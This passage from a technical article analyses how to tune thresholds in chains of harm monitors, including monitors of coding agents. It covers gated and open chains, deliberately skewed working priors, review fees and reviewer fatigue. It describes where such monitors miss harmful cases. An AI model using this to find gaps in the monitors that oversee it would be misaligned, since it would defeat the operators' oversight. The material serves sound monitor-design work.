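| Gated, stage 1 tuned for itself, stage 2 adjusts | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.2% | 45.3% | 0.103 |
| Gated, both tuned for the chain | 0.49 | 0.49 | 2.7% | 28.4% | 0.083 |
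| Open, stage 1 tuned for itself, stage 2 adjusts | 0.90 | 0.20 after a flag, 1.11 after a pass | 2.5% | 27.8% | 0.081 |
| Open, both tuned for the chain | 0.66 | 0.38 after a flag, 1.22 after a pass | 2.7% | 24.8% | 0.077 |

The two monitors in the second row do worse together than one monitor, even though each has the threshold that would be best for it alone, because a harmful case now has to exceed a high threshold twice to be caught. Letting the second monitor adjust for seeing only flagged cases recovers part of the loss, but it can't recover the 42% of harmful cases that the first monitor has already let through.

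When the designer tunes both monitors for the chain, both thresholds are about 0.489. The second monitor then flags 16.4% of the harmless cases it sees and 84.6% of the harmful ones. The first monitor's odds of "harmless" are 99 × 0.164 / 0.846, or about 19 to 1, so it acts as if about 5% of cases were harmful instead of 1%. In 100,000 cases, of which 1,000 are harmful, the chain misses 284 harmful cases, down from 453. However, it also raises about 1,400 more false alarms, and the second monitor reviews about 17,100 cases instead of 4,100.

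The cost falls by 19%, from 0.103 to 0.083. In the open chain, with the same two monitors and the same cases, tuning the first monitor for the chain lowers the cost by less than 5%, because the second monitor can catch a case that the first has wrongly passed. Tuning also removes most of the disadvantage of gating. The gated chain's cost per case is 0.022 higher than the open chain's when the first monitor is tuned for itself, and 0.007 higher when both are tuned for the chain.

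Tuning both monitors for a gated chain gives a large gain when harm is rare enough, relative to its severity, that a monitor working alone would let much of it pass. But in the earlier example, where 70% of cases are harmful, this tuning lowers the risk only from 0.235 to 0.233. The threshold the first monitor would use alone is already so low that it misses just 9% of harmful cases, which leaves little to recover.

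Tuning both thresholds for the chain matters more when the first monitor is weak. Suppose the second monitor is unchanged but the first has noise of σ = 1, as a cheap filter might. The first monitor's single-monitor threshold is 2.10, at which it misses 86% of harmful cases. If it keeps that threshold, the chain's expected loss is 0.180 per case even after the second monitor adjusts, compared with 0.120 for running the second monitor alone on everything. Tuning both thresholds for the chain lowers the filter's threshold to −0.44 and the expected loss to 0.115. The filter then flags two thirds of harmless cases and misses about 7.5% of harmful ones. A filter this weak is useful for clearing about a third of the traffic and should leave the rest to the better monitor.

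### When only the passed cases go on

Some systems have the opposite wiring. A first stage blocks what it flags for good, as a list of banned commands does, and everything else goes to a second monitor. A flag is now final, so F2(flag) is 1 and M2(flag) is 0. With F2 and M2 for the second monitor's error rates on the cases it sees, the condition is

q1 / (1 − q1) = [p0 / (1 − p0)] × (1 − F2) / M2

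A useful monitor passes harmless cases more often than harmful ones, so the last factor is above 1. The first monitor should act as if harm were rarer than it is and flag only on stronger evidence, because the second monitor may still catch harmful cases the first one passes, but nobody can undo the first one's false alarms. With harm at 1%, σ = 0.5 and misses counted as 20 times as bad as false alarms, both thresholds are about 1.05, and the first monitor acts as if harm were about 0.55% of cases. Tuning for the chain lowers the loss from 0.098 to 0.093.

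A designer therefore has to know how the monitors are connected before changing a threshold. With the same evidence and costs, the same monitor should have a threshold of 0.49 if its flags go on for review, 0.90 if it works alone and 1.05 if its flags are final.

### Longer chains

The same reasoning covers a monitor anywhere in the chain. Suppose it has seen a history h of earlier verdicts. Its working odds of "harmless" should be the product of three factors:

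[p0 / (1 − p0)] × [P(h | harmless) / P(h | harmful)] × [rise in the final false-positive rate if it flags instead of passing] / [fall in the final miss rate if it flags instead of passing]

The last factor is conditional on the history h. The first monitor has no history, so the middle factor drops out. For the last monitor, flagging instead of passing raises the final false-positive rate from 0 to 1 and lowers the final miss rate from 1 to 0. The last factor is therefore 1, and only the update remains.

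In an open chain, a monitor needs a separate threshold for every history it might see. The second monitor has two, the third has four, and a chain of N monitors has 2^N − 1 in total, which is seven for three monitors and 1,023 for ten. If each monitor sees only the verdict immediately before its own, the total is 2N − 1. A gated chain needs only N, because every case that reaches a given monitor has the same history of flags.

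Solving all the equations at once is rarely practical. The usual method is to improve one monitor at a time:

1. Give every monitor a starting threshold, such as the one that would be best for it alone.
2. Hold all the monitors but one fixed, and choose that monitor's thresholds to minimise the risk of the final verdict.
3. Recalculate the error rates of the monitors after it, then do the same for the next monitor.
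4. Go round the chain until a full round brings no worthwhile reduction in risk.
5. Repeat from several different starting thresholds and keep the best result.

Tsitsiklis describes this as a standard technique for minimising a function of many variables. The risk never rises from one step to the next, and in practice the method usually settles within a reasonable number of rounds. In the gated example, successive steps from starting thresholds of 0.90 and 0.20 lower the risk from 0.103 to 0.090, 0.086, 0.084 and then 0.083. One variant resets the final decision rule after every change to an earlier monitor, on the grounds that the final rule matters most. Tsitsiklis knew of no comparison between the two versions.

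Changing one monitor at a time is important because simultaneous changes can overshoot. In a gated chain of three monitors with σ = 0.5, again with 1% harm and a miss counted as equal to 20 false alarms, the best thresholds are all about 0.30 and the loss is 0.065. Suppose three teams each work out the best response to the other two and all switch at once. Each team becomes lenient because the others are strict, then becomes strict again once all three are lenient. Starting from 0.90, the thresholds end up swinging between about 0.66 and −0.14 without settling. The loss alternates between 0.116 and 0.236, and the higher figure is worse than flagging nothing.

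The method can also stop at a poor set of thresholds. Suppose that neither monitor in the two-stage gated chain ever flags anything. If only the first starts to flag, the second still passes every case, and if only the second starts to flag, no cases reach it. Neither change lowers the cost, so the procedure stops at 0.200 when 0.083 is available. From a less extreme start, with the second threshold at 2, the procedure does reach 0.489. Tsitsiklis points out that, in general, a set of thresholds that no single monitor can improve may still not be the best, even among nearby sets, because changing two thresholds together might reduce the cost.

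*Bayesian Design of Tandem Networks for Distributed Detection With Multi-bit Sensor Decisions* (2014) applies the one-at-a-time approach to chains of any length in which each monitor can send more than a yes or no. The method performs well against the few existing benchmark designs, but it is only guaranteed to move towards a local optimum, so it needs to be run from several starting points. For a short gated chain, it is safer to check every combination of thresholds. With 100 candidate thresholds per monitor, there are 10,000 combinations for two monitors and a million for three, few enough for a computer to check them all.

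### When the monitors' errors are related

The formulas for q1 also assume that the monitors' scores are independent given the truth. Without independence, the best rule for a monitor may not be a threshold. Tsitsiklis gives an example in which two monitors receive the same evidence, graded from 1 to 4, and report to a judge that has evidence of its own. If one monitor flags grades 3 and 4 and the other flags grades 2 and 4, the judge can work out the exact grade from the two verdicts. Two thresholds can separate the four grades into only three groups. The second monitor's rule looks wrong as a judgement about harm, since it flags grade 2 and passes grade 3, but it lets the judge tell grade 1 from grade 2 and grade 3 from grade 4, which the first verdict alone does not.

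Finding the best rules in this general setting is hard. Tsitsiklis reports that even with two monitors and a judge that sees only their yes-or-no messages, deciding whether any pair of rules can reach a given error probability is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every such problem quickly unless P = NP. Using thresholds anyway gives up some performance but may still work reasonably well.

A designer who uses only thresholds can avoid the independence assumption by measuring the chain as a whole. Both monitors score the same labelled cases, and for each pair of thresholds the designer counts how many harmless cases the chain would flag and how many harmful ones it would miss. These counts include any errors the monitors share. In a gated chain, this requires running the second monitor on a sample of cases that the first one cleared, because a lower first threshold would send some of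 them to the second monitor and the ordinary logs contain no second score for them.

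## Priors that should differ from the base rate when monitors do not know each other's rules

The last monitor in a chain should start from the true base rate if it knows the earlier monitors' error rates. Rhim and Goyal found that if it doesn't know them, the final verdict has the lowest risk when every monitor, including the last, acts on a wrong base rate. The improvement is small, and it disappears when the designer can tell the last monitor those error rates.

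### The model

Each monitor has its own score for the case and sees all the earlier verdicts. The scores are independent given the truth, the monitors agree on the loss from each error, and only the last verdict takes effect. Each monitor also has its own working prior q and chooses the threshold that would minimise its expected loss if q were correct, ignoring the monitors after it.

A monitor doesn't know which priors the others use, so it interprets their earlier verdicts under the unusual assumption that they share its own prior. In the later version by Seo and colleagues, it also assumes that the other monitors' scores are exactly as noisy as its own. To estimate another monitor's prior, it would need many of that monitor's verdicts, which Seo and colleagues consider often infeasible to collect, particularly if the verdicts are anonymous.

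The second monitor's thresholds therefore depend on its own prior, not the first monitor's. Changing the first monitor's prior changes only how often the second monitor sees a flag rather than a pass. A designer who knows the true base rate can choose both priors, for example by training each monitor on data with a different share of harmful cases.

### How a monitor reads a series of verdicts

Let F(q) and M(q) be the false-positive rate and miss rate of a monitor that acts on prior q and has the same noise as the monitor doing the calculation. The first monitor has no verdicts to read and applies the single-monitor rule with q1. The second starts from odds of "harmless" of q2 / (1 − q2) and updates them on the first verdict:

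after a flag: new odds = q2 / (1 − q2) × F(q2) / (1 − M(q2))

after a pass: new odds = q2 / (1 − q2) × (1 − F(q2)) / M(q2)

The third monitor does this calculation with q3 in place of q2 and converts the result back to a probability, r. This is its estimate of the probability that the second monitor assigned just before looking at its own score. The third monitor then repeats the calculation for the second verdict, with r in place of q3. Later monitors do the same, one step per verdict, and need only the latest value of r at each step.

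With a working prior of 0.3, equal costs and σ = 1, the third monitor reaches these results:

| Verdicts from stages 1 and 2 | Probability of harm | Stage 3 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, flag | 81% | −0.94 |
| Pass, flag | 65% | −0.13 |
| Flag, pass | 38% | 0.99 |
| Pass, pass | 26% | 1.55 |

The two middle rows each contain one flag and one pass, but the probability of harm is 65% when the flag came second and 38% when it came first. The second verdict counts for more because the second monitor took the first verdict into account.

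The effect grows with the number of verdicts that a monitor contradicts. Suppose the first four monitors all pass a case. The probability of harm falls from 70% to 36%, 26%, 21% and then 18%, with each pass lowering it by less. The fifth monitor's threshold is then 2.02. If it flags anyway, the odds of harm rise by a factor of 7.1 and the probability rises to 61%. The same monitor's flag at the start of the chain would have raised the odds by a factor of only 1.43. One dissenting verdict can therefore reverse most of the effect of four that agree, which a designer who only counts flags would miss.

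If the monitors differ in accuracy and nobody knows which are more accurate, a verdict that contradicts the earlier ones is informative for another reason. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes a result by Callander and Hörner about diners who choose a restaurant in turn. Two tourists go in, and the third person, who may be a local, turns away. The fourth should follow the third, because someone who rejects a restaurant after seeing two others choose it is probably well informed.

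These inferences are valid only if the dissenting monitor saw the earlier verdicts and weighted them properly. If the fifth monitor had judged the case without seeing those verdicts, using its ordinary threshold of −0.35, its flag would raise the probability of harm from 18% to 24%. A sixth monitor that wrongly assumed the fifth had seen the four passes would estimate that probability at 61%.

### Two wrong priors that do better than the true one

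For the running example (p0 = 0.3), Rhim and Goyal calculated the risk of the second verdict for every pair of working priors. The risk is lowest when the first monitor uses 0.38 and the second uses 0.23. The table compares this pair with the true prior and with the two cases in which only one monitor changes its prior.

| Stage 1 prior | Stage 2 prior | False alarms per 1,000 cases | Misses per 1,000 cases | Bayes risk |
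|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 161 | 61 | 0.2214 |
| 0.38 | 0.30 | 135 | 85 | 0.2199 |
| 0.30 | 0.23 | 175 | 48 | 0.2228 |
| 0.38 | 0.23 | 147 | 71 | 0.2186 |

Moving the second monitor's prior away from the true base rate helps only if the first monitor's prior moves too. If the second monitor's prior alone moves, to 0.23, the risk is higher than if both had stayed at the base rate.

Harm is more likely than not in this example, and the first monitor acts as if it were less likely than it is. When both kinds of error are equally bad, the model is symmetrical, so the adjustments are the same size but in the opposite direction when harm is less likely than not. If 30% of cases are harmful, the first monitor should act as if 38% were, and the second as if 23% were.

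Rhim and Goyal call the first monitor open-minded because it gives the unlikely hypothesis more weight than the base rate justifies, and Seo and colleagues call the last monitor closed-minded because it gives that hypothesis less. In a chain of three equally good monitors, the first two should be open-minded and the last closed-minded, unless the base rate and the penalties for errors balance, in which case each monitor's best prior is the base rate.

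### Why the first monitor should be open-minded

A verdict that mostly reflects the monitor's prior gives the next monitor little information about the evidence. At the true prior of 0.30, the first monitor flags 83% of all cases. Moving its prior to 0.38 lowers the share flagged to 74%. A flag then multiplies the odds of harm by 1.69 instead of 1.43. A pass becomes weaker evidence, multiplying the odds by 0.32 instead of 0.24, but passes are much rarer than flags, so the change is worthwhile.

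The size of the adjustment follows from the cases in which the first verdict makes a difference. With a prior of 0.23, the second monitor has a threshold of −0.94 after a flag and 0.99 after a pass. If its score is above 0.99 it flags whatever the first monitor did, and if its score is below −0.94 it passes. The first verdict decides the outcome only when the second monitor's score is between these two values. This happens in 66% of harmless cases and 47% of harmful ones. Among the cases that the first verdict decides, the share of harmless ones is therefore

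0.3 × 0.665 / (0.3 × 0.665 + 0.7 × 0.470) = 0.38

The first monitor's best working prior is the base rate among the cases that its verdict will decide, because its verdict has no effect in the others.

This also explains which way the first monitor's prior should move. When harm is common, the second monitor flags readily, so both of its thresholds are low, and so are the scores that leave it undecided. Low scores are more frequent in harmless cases than in harmful ones. When harm is rare, the undecided scores are high, and these are more frequent in harmful cases. With Gaussian noise, a designer can find the direction by averaging the second monitor's two thresholds. The first monitor should act as if harm were rarer than it is when the average is below the neutral score of 1/2, and as if harm were more common when the average is above it.

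As in the previous section, the first monitor gives up some accuracy to help the second. Da Col, Rojas and Krishnamurthy (2025) found a similar trade-off in *On Word-of-Mouth and Private-Prior Sequential Social Learning*, which studies a different kind of chain, where agents estimate a changing quantity and pass on noisy estimates. When every agent adopts the last agent's estimate as its starting point, the last agent is more accurate than if each kept its own, and the first is less accurate.

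### What the last monitor compensates for

The second monitor doesn't know that the first now needs stronger evidence to flag, so it treats the first monitor's flags as weaker evidence of harm than they are, and its passes as stronger evidence of harmlessness than they are. If the second monitor keeps its prior of 0.30 for "harmless", both mistakes make it flag too rarely. Lowering that prior to 0.23 counteracts them.

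| How the second monitor reads the first, whose prior is 0.38 | Threshold after a flag | Threshold after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| With its own prior of 0.30 | −0.71 | 1.06 |
| With its own prior of 0.23 | −0.94 | 0.99 |
| With the true prior and the first monitor's real error rates | −0.87 | 0.79 |

The correction is crude because no single working prior puts both thresholds where they should be. At 0.23, the threshold after a flag is slightly too low, and the threshold after a pass is still much too high.

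A prior works poorly as a correction partly because it affects both the monitor's starting point and how the monitor reads earlier verdicts. If the second monitor raises its prior for "harmless", it starts out less inclined to flag. But it also assumes that the first monitor was less inclined to flag, so it takes a flag as stronger evidence of harm and a pass as weaker evidence of harmlessness. The starting point always has the larger effect when there is one earlier verdict, and also in a longer chain with Gaussian noise.

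When several advisers report independently to a judge, the second effect can be larger. This explains why, in the star network, the best prior for a judge with two advisers is 0.737, although only 30% of cases are harmless. Compared with a prior of 0.30, this lowers the judge's threshold from −1.07 to −1.58 after two flags, from 0.70 to 0.26 after one flag and one pass, and from 2.47 to 2.11 after two passes. The judge therefore flags more readily in every case, even though its prior assigns a lower probability to harm. So the last monitor's closed-mindedness is specific to the chain, but in both the chain and the star, the final monitor needs to flag more readily when the earlier monitors have become more reluctant to flag.

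### What is proved, and for which kinds of evidence

The formula for the first monitor's best prior holds for any continuous evidence whose likelihood ratio rises with the score. Rhim and Goyal conclude from it that the best priors generally differ from the true prior. They tried to establish the direction of the difference only for Gaussian noise.

Their 2012 proof of the direction in which the best priors differ from the base rate depends on an inequality between products of Gaussian integrals. They could not prove the inequality, so they stated it as a conjecture and supported it with plots for two distances between the harmless and harmful averages. They also took it as obvious that the best priors always rise and fall with the true prior.

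Seo and colleagues later proved the inequality. Let x = ln(c10 · q2 / (c01 · (1 − q2))), which is zero when the second monitor's prior balances the costs, and let g(x) be the value of x after that monitor sees a flag.

1. Because the Gaussian model is symmetrical, a pass changes x to −g(−x). The second monitor's two thresholds therefore average less than 1/2 exactly when g(x) is less than g(−x).
2. The slope of g is 1 minus the slope, at some point, of a function called the inverse Mills ratio, which is the height of the bell curve at a point divided by the area beyond it. That slope is always between 0 and 1, so g always increases.
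3. Since g increases, g(x) is less than g(−x) exactly when x is negative.

With equal costs, this means the first monitor's best prior is above p0 exactly when the second monitor's is below one half. The theorem doesn't determine whether the second prior is above or below one half. In the curves Seo and colleagues computed for equally good monitors, it is on the same side of one half as p0 and further from one half. The last monitor's closed-mindedness is therefore a numerical finding, and the curves look different when the last monitor is much more accurate than the first.

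The economics paper *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism* (Smith, Sørensen and Tian, 2021) studies the direction under more general conditions. It considers a long series of people who each act on a private signal and earlier people's actions. A planner chooses everyone's decision rule to maximise the total welfare of the series, and everyone knows the rules. The planner makes people lean against the more likely state, and more strongly the more likely it is. This result holds if the signals satisfy a log-concavity condition, as standard continuous distributions do, but can fail otherwise. The condition is equivalent to requiring that a higher starting belief always leads to a higher belief after the same action, which is also the property of g in the second step of the Gaussian proof.

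In the Gaussian case, leaning against the likelier state means being open-minded, but in other cases it can mean less than that, even when the condition holds. In one of Smith and colleagues' examples, a professor and then a student each choose between two research topics, H and L, hoping to pick the one that will be in fashion. A signal in favour of H has a likelihood ratio of at most 2, while a signal in favour of L can be arbitrarily strong. By their formula, if the probability of H is 30%, a professor who cares only about the student's success should act as if it were 42%, which is open-minded. But if the probability of H is 80%, the professor should act as if it were 82%, which slightly favours the likelier topic and so is not open-minded.

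The previous section's analysis of gated chains explains why. If the professor chooses L, no signal for H is strong enough to change the student's mind, so the student always chooses L too. L is then final, like a pass in a gated chain, so the professor should favour H at every base rate. A designer is in a similar position if the monitors can find strong evidence that a case is harmless but only weak evidence that it is harmful. The Gaussian pattern could then give the wrong direction, so the designer should instead calculate the share of harmless cases among those the first verdict decides.

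### How the gain compares with knowing the error rates

In the running example, the best wrong priors reduce the risk by only 0.0028. Seo and colleagues found a similarly small effect with noise variances of 0.8 and 1, where using the true prior instead of the best priors raised the risk by at most about 0.0039 at any base rate.

Telling the second monitor how often the first one errs works better, because the risk can then fall to 0.2174, the minimum from the previous section. The last monitor then goes back to using the true base rate as its prior, because it has nothing left to compensate for.

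The best wrong priors are also hard to use. To calculate 0.38 and 0.23, the designer has to know the true base rate and how noisy both monitors are. A designer who knows all this can instead work out the first monitor's error rates and build them into the second monitor's thresholds. Wrong priors are therefore useful only when the designer can change the last monitor's prior but not the way it reads verdicts. The designer would also have to check that the monitor reads verdicts as the model assumes.

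The monitors' owners would not arrive at these priors independently either. Seo and colleagues let the last monitor choose between a first monitor with the best wrong prior and one with the true prior. When the two stages are equally noisy, a last monitor that has the best wrong prior itself always makes the worse choice. In the example, its prior that a case is harmless is 0.23. If that were the true rate, the ideal first monitor would have a prior of about 0.30, so the last monitor would reject the one with 0.38. The designer therefore has to evaluate the whole chain at the true base rate.

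### When the error rates are missing

A designer often doesn't know the first monitor's error rates, especially if another company supplies the monitor. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free model that flags harmful text and images. For each category of harm, it gives one measure of accuracy, the area under the precision–recall curve, which ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. This figure summarises performance across all thresholds, so a designer can't use it to find the false-positive rate or miss rate that the next monitor needs, which are the rates at the threshold where the model raises its flag. The tests date from the model's release in September 2024.

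Measured error rates can go out of date. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and warns developers that policies based on the service's scores may need recalibration. If the monitor is a language model, rewording its instructions can change how readily it flags. The cases can also change. An unchanged filter that was tested on ordinary programming may raise many more false alarms when users start doing security research.

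Changing the first monitor's threshold without telling the second can raise the risk far more than the best wrong priors lower it. Suppose both monitors use the true base rate, and an update raises the first monitor's threshold from −0.35 to 1. If the second monitor keeps interpreting the first's verdicts using the old error rates, the risk of the final verdict rises from 0.221 to 0.272, which is worse than the 0.253 of one monitor alone. If the second monitor has the new error rates, the risk is only 0.227. Lacking those rates therefore adds 0.045 to the risk, about 16 times the reduction from using the best wrong priors.

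The designer can detect a change this large without any labelled cases, because the share of cases the first monitor flags would drop from 83% to 40%. A change in the traffic could also shift the flag rate, so the designer can keep a fixed set of cases and run them through the first monitor at regular intervals. If the verdicts on those cases shift by more than they normally vary between runs, the monitor has changed.

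Updating the error rates requires labelled cases, but the estimates don't have to be very precise. When the first monitor's prior moves from 0.30 to 0.38, its false-positive rate falls by 14 percentage points and its miss rate rises by 7. A second monitor that uses the true base rate but doesn't know about the change has a risk of 0.2199 instead of 0.2177, which is about 1% higher. In this example, 200 labelled harmless cases and 200 harmful ones would be enough to estimate the false-positive rate to within about 7 percentage points and the miss rate to within about 4.

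## Unequal costs of misses, false alarms and further review

In most of the examples so far, a miss and a false alarm had the same cost, and none of the examples included a cost for the second monitor's time. In practice, a miss may cost thousands of times as much as a false alarm, and a second review may take a person several minutes.

### One number for the base rate and the costs

Let F and M be the false-positive rate and miss rate of a chain's final verdict. Dividing the Bayes risk by c01 · (1 − p0) leaves

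T · F + M, where T = c10 · p0 / (c01 · (1 − p0))

Dividing the risk by a constant doesn't change which thresholds minimize it, so the thresholds in a chain depend on the base rate and the costs only through T, as a lone monitor's threshold does.

A designer can therefore convert results for equal costs into results for unequal ones. In the running example, T is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. If a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm, T has the same value when 56% of cases are harmless. The best wrong priors of 0.38 and 0.23 become 0.65 and 0.47, because their odds triple.

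### Where the true base rate is best for every stage

T equals 1 when p0 = c01 / (c10 + c01). With Gaussian noise, substituting this value into the formula for the first monitor's working prior gives back the true base rate:

1. A first monitor that uses the true prior has the neutral threshold of 1/2, so its false-positive rate equals its miss rate.
2. A flag then multiplies the odds of harm by the same factor by which a pass divides them. The second monitor's two thresholds are equally far from 1/2, one on each side.
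3. By symmetry, F2(flag) = M2(pass) and F2(pass) = M2(flag). The rise in the second monitor's false-positive rate after a flag therefore equals the fall in its miss rate, their ratio is 1, and q1 = p0.

With σ = 1, the first monitor makes each type of error 30.9% of the time. The second monitor's thresholds are −0.31 and 1.31, and the rise and the fall are both 0.525. The second monitor has no bias to correct, so it should use p0 too. Seo and colleagues proved that this holds for any noise levels in the two monitors. Their proof relies on the symmetry of Gaussian noise, so the balance point can lie elsewhere if evidence of harm is stronger or weaker than evidence of harmlessness.

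At this point the base rate and the costs cancel out, and the first verdict depends only on which way the evidence points. Moving the threshold in either direction would make the verdict less useful to the second monitor.

### Three costs for the same rare harm

Suppose one case in 1,000 is harmful, both monitors have noise of σ = 0.5, and the second is given the first one's error rates. The table gives the best thresholds for three costs of a miss.

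| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | T | One monitor alone | First monitor, open chain | First monitor, gated chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9 | 1.65 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 999 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | −0.65 | 0.02 | −0.67 |

In the open chain, if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the first monitor should lean towards flagging and act as if one case in 70 were harmful. If a miss is 999 times as bad, the monitor should use the true rate of harm. If a miss is 100,000 times as bad, it should lean towards passing and act as if one case in 14,000 were harmful. Harm is equally rare in all three examples, so the designer can't tell from its rarity alone which way to adjust the first monitor.

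In a gated chain, the first monitor leans towards flagging however misses and false alarms are weighted, because a pass is final. The difference from the open chain matters most when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. A first monitor with the open chain's threshold of 0.02 would pass about 2.5% of harmful cases. If those passes were final and a miss were as bad as 100,000 false alarms, the average loss per case would equal about 2.5 false alarms, compared with only one if the monitor flagged everything.

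Rhim and Goyal plotted the best priors for chains of two and three monitors with c10 = 1 and c01 = 3. These priors all equal the true base rate at p0 = 0.75 instead of 0.5. Below 0.75, every monitor except the last should act as if harm were rarer than it is, and the last should act as if it were more common. Above 0.75, the directions reverse. When p0 is between 0.5 and 0.75, harm is less likely than not, yet the first monitor should treat it as even less likely, so "open-minded" is a misleading name for this adjustment when costs are unequal.

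### Adding a fee for review

In an open chain, every case reaches the second monitor, so a cost per case adds a fixed total and does not change the best thresholds. In a gated chain, only the cases that the first monitor sends on incur this cost. Let k be the cost of sending on one case, including computation, delay and human time. As before, F2 and D2 are the second monitor's false-positive and detection rates on the cases it sees.

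Sending on a harmless case costs k, plus c10 · F2 for the false alarms that may follow. Sending on a harmful case also costs k but saves c01 · D2. The first monitor should send a case on when

P(harmful | y) · (c01 · D2 − k) > P(harmless | y) · (c10 · F2 + k)

Bayes' theorem turns this into a threshold on the likelihood ratio:

L(y) > p0 · (c10 · F2 + k) / [(1 − p0) · (c01 · D2 − k)]

A monitor with a trustworthy probability can instead send on every case where P(harmful | y) is above (c10 · F2 + k) / (c10 · F2 + c01 · D2). If k is at least c01 · D2, it should send nothing on.

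The fee k has already been incurred when the second monitor decides, so it doesn't appear in that monitor's rule. The fee still changes the second threshold, because the cases that reach the second monitor are more suspicious. In the earlier gated example, with 1% harm and a miss as bad as 20 false alarms, a fee of one tenth of a false alarm raises the first threshold from 0.49 to 0.64 and lowers the second from 0.49 to 0.39. The share of cases reviewed falls from 17% to about 10.5%.

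### When review is not worth its fee

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model as a judge of coding agents' work. On 216 test runs, the model detected 95.4% of the harmful ones and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones, at $0.0003 per step. Runs in the dataset average 12.7 steps, so reviewing one costs about 0.4 cents.

Suppose one run in 1,000 is harmful, a false alarm costs $10 and a miss costs $1,000. If review by a second monitor this accurate were free, the first monitor should send on every run whose probability of harm is above 0.059%. Including the judge's real fee barely changes this threshold. If a person with the same error rates reviewed the runs instead, at $2 each, the threshold would rise to 0.27%. The next table shows the results for 100,000 runs when the first monitor has σ = 0.5 and the two monitors' errors are independent given whether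 the run is harmful.

| Arrangement | Runs reviewed | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 0 | 0 | 100 | $100,000 |
| First monitor alone | 0 | 1,572 | 56 | $71,700 |
| Review at $2, threshold ignores the fee | 23,200 | 1,297 | 14 | $73,800 |
| Review at $2, threshold includes the fee | 6,800 | 378 | 34 | $51,300 |

Setting the threshold without accounting for the fee makes the chain cost more than the first monitor alone, although the chain catches far more harm. Even with the right threshold, reviewing every flag loses its advantage when the fee reaches about $8.

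The first monitor can do better if it can block a case without review, as well as allow it or send it to review. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied this kind of three-way choice for predictions of river water dangerously warm for salmon. They set the cost of a miss at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. If the reviewer is never wrong, a day should go to review when its probability of harm is between 1/100, or 1%, and 1 − 1/3, or 67%. Outside that range, the automatic decision has a lower expected cost.

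Reviewers' mistakes narrow the range of harm probabilities for which review is worthwhile. In the dollar example, a $2 review is worthwhile only when the probability of harm is between 0.27% and 13%. Above 13%, the monitor should block the run without review, because the reviewer would let through 4.6% of harmful runs and each one costs $1,000. If a review costs more than about $8.90, no run is worth reviewing.

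Low thresholds also require accurate estimates of small probabilities. Yu and colleagues' learned risk estimator ranked the classifier's errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence score did, but led to a higher cost (0.567 per day against 0.416). It had to estimate risks of around 1% after training on only 1,195 examples.

A cheap first stage saves on review fees, but the saving may be small compared with the harm from what the stage misses. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which describes a screener for work produced by language-model agents, states that a screener saves money only if it costs less than the reviews it avoids. In StepShield, a free pattern-matching filter settled 74.2% of steps and left the rest to the judge, and the detection rate fell from 95.4% to 75.9%. At the dollar costs above, the filter would save about 0.3 cents per run in fees but add about 20 cents in losses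 from misses.

### Fixed review capacity

Designers often have a fixed number of reviewers instead of a price per review. Suppose the reviewers can check only 1,000 of the 100,000 runs in the dollar example. If the first monitor can't block runs, it has to raise its threshold to 1.17 to stay within that limit. That threshold would also be best if reviewers were unlimited and each review cost about $13, so the limit implies a fee k of about $13. One more review would save that much in errors. If a review actually costs $2, the team should hire more reviewers. Because the implied fee is above the $10 cost of a false alarm, the first monitor should also be blocking some runs outright.

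In a longer chain with one budget, the best thresholds are those at which the last unit of spending adds the same accuracy at every stage. Otherwise, moving some of the budget from one stage to another would raise accuracy. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) derives this for cascades in which cheap language models pass difficult questions to expensive ones.

Yu and colleagues show that when the first monitor can block cases itself, a limited review budget should go to the cases where review has the largest expected saving. These are not necessarily the most suspicious cases. In the dollar example, a reviewer's time is better spent on a run with a 1% probability of harm than on one with a 50% probability, which the monitor should just block.

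The implicit cost of further review also changes with the workload. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models people who check AI-generated drafts while other work waits. Checking a draft is worthwhile only if its probability of error exceeds a threshold, which is proportional to the cost of the delay that checking causes. In one example, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers then check a smaller share of drafts when more of them are wrong, so designers should plan review capacity for these periods rather than for an average day.

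Overloaded reviewers may also make more mistakes. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested a guard on 125 actions by coding agents, most of them hard to judge. Allowing one of the most dangerous actions counted 50 times as much as a false alarm, and under this weighting the best policy was to send almost everything to a person. Turan then simulated a reviewer who is perfect for 25 reviews and becomes less reliable with each one after that. Sending everything to this reviewer let 57% of dangerous actions through, compared with 42% when the guard sent 64% of actions. This result depends on a rate of fatigue that Turan assumed and did not measure in people. If fatigue is real, k should include the harm that each extra review does to later ones.

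### Stages with different owners

The formulas assume that all monitors share the same costs. A company that supplies a filter may lose customers over false alarms and bear little of the cost of a miss. Because only T matters, a supplier that values misses at a tenth of their real cost sets the same threshold as one that uses the right costs but underestimates the odds of harm tenfold. A team that doesn't pay for the reviews it causes will act as if k were zero, which in the dollar example raises the total from $51,300 to $73,800.

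The chain's owner can correct this by charging the first monitor's team k for each case it sends on, c10 for each final false alarm and c01 for each final miss. The threshold that minimises the team's total charge is then also the best one for the chain. But charging for misses requires finding them, for example by reviewing a random sample of passed cases.

Without such an arrangement, there may be no set of thresholds that every owner considers best. *Binary Signaling under Subjective Priors and Costs as a Game* (2018) notes that different priors can turn a team problem into a game, even with the same costs. *Hypothesis Testing under Subjective Priors and Costs as a Signaling Game* (2019) includes the extreme case of a sender who loses when the receiver decides correctly. A designer who suspects such a conflict should measure the supplier's error rates independently.

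### When the cost of a miss is uncertain

Few teams can say what a miss costs to within a factor of ten. They can still compare two candidate settings, a and b, where b flags more readily. Without review fees, b is better once the cost of a miss exceeds

c10 · p0 · (F_b − F_a) / [(1 − p0) · (M_a − M_b)]

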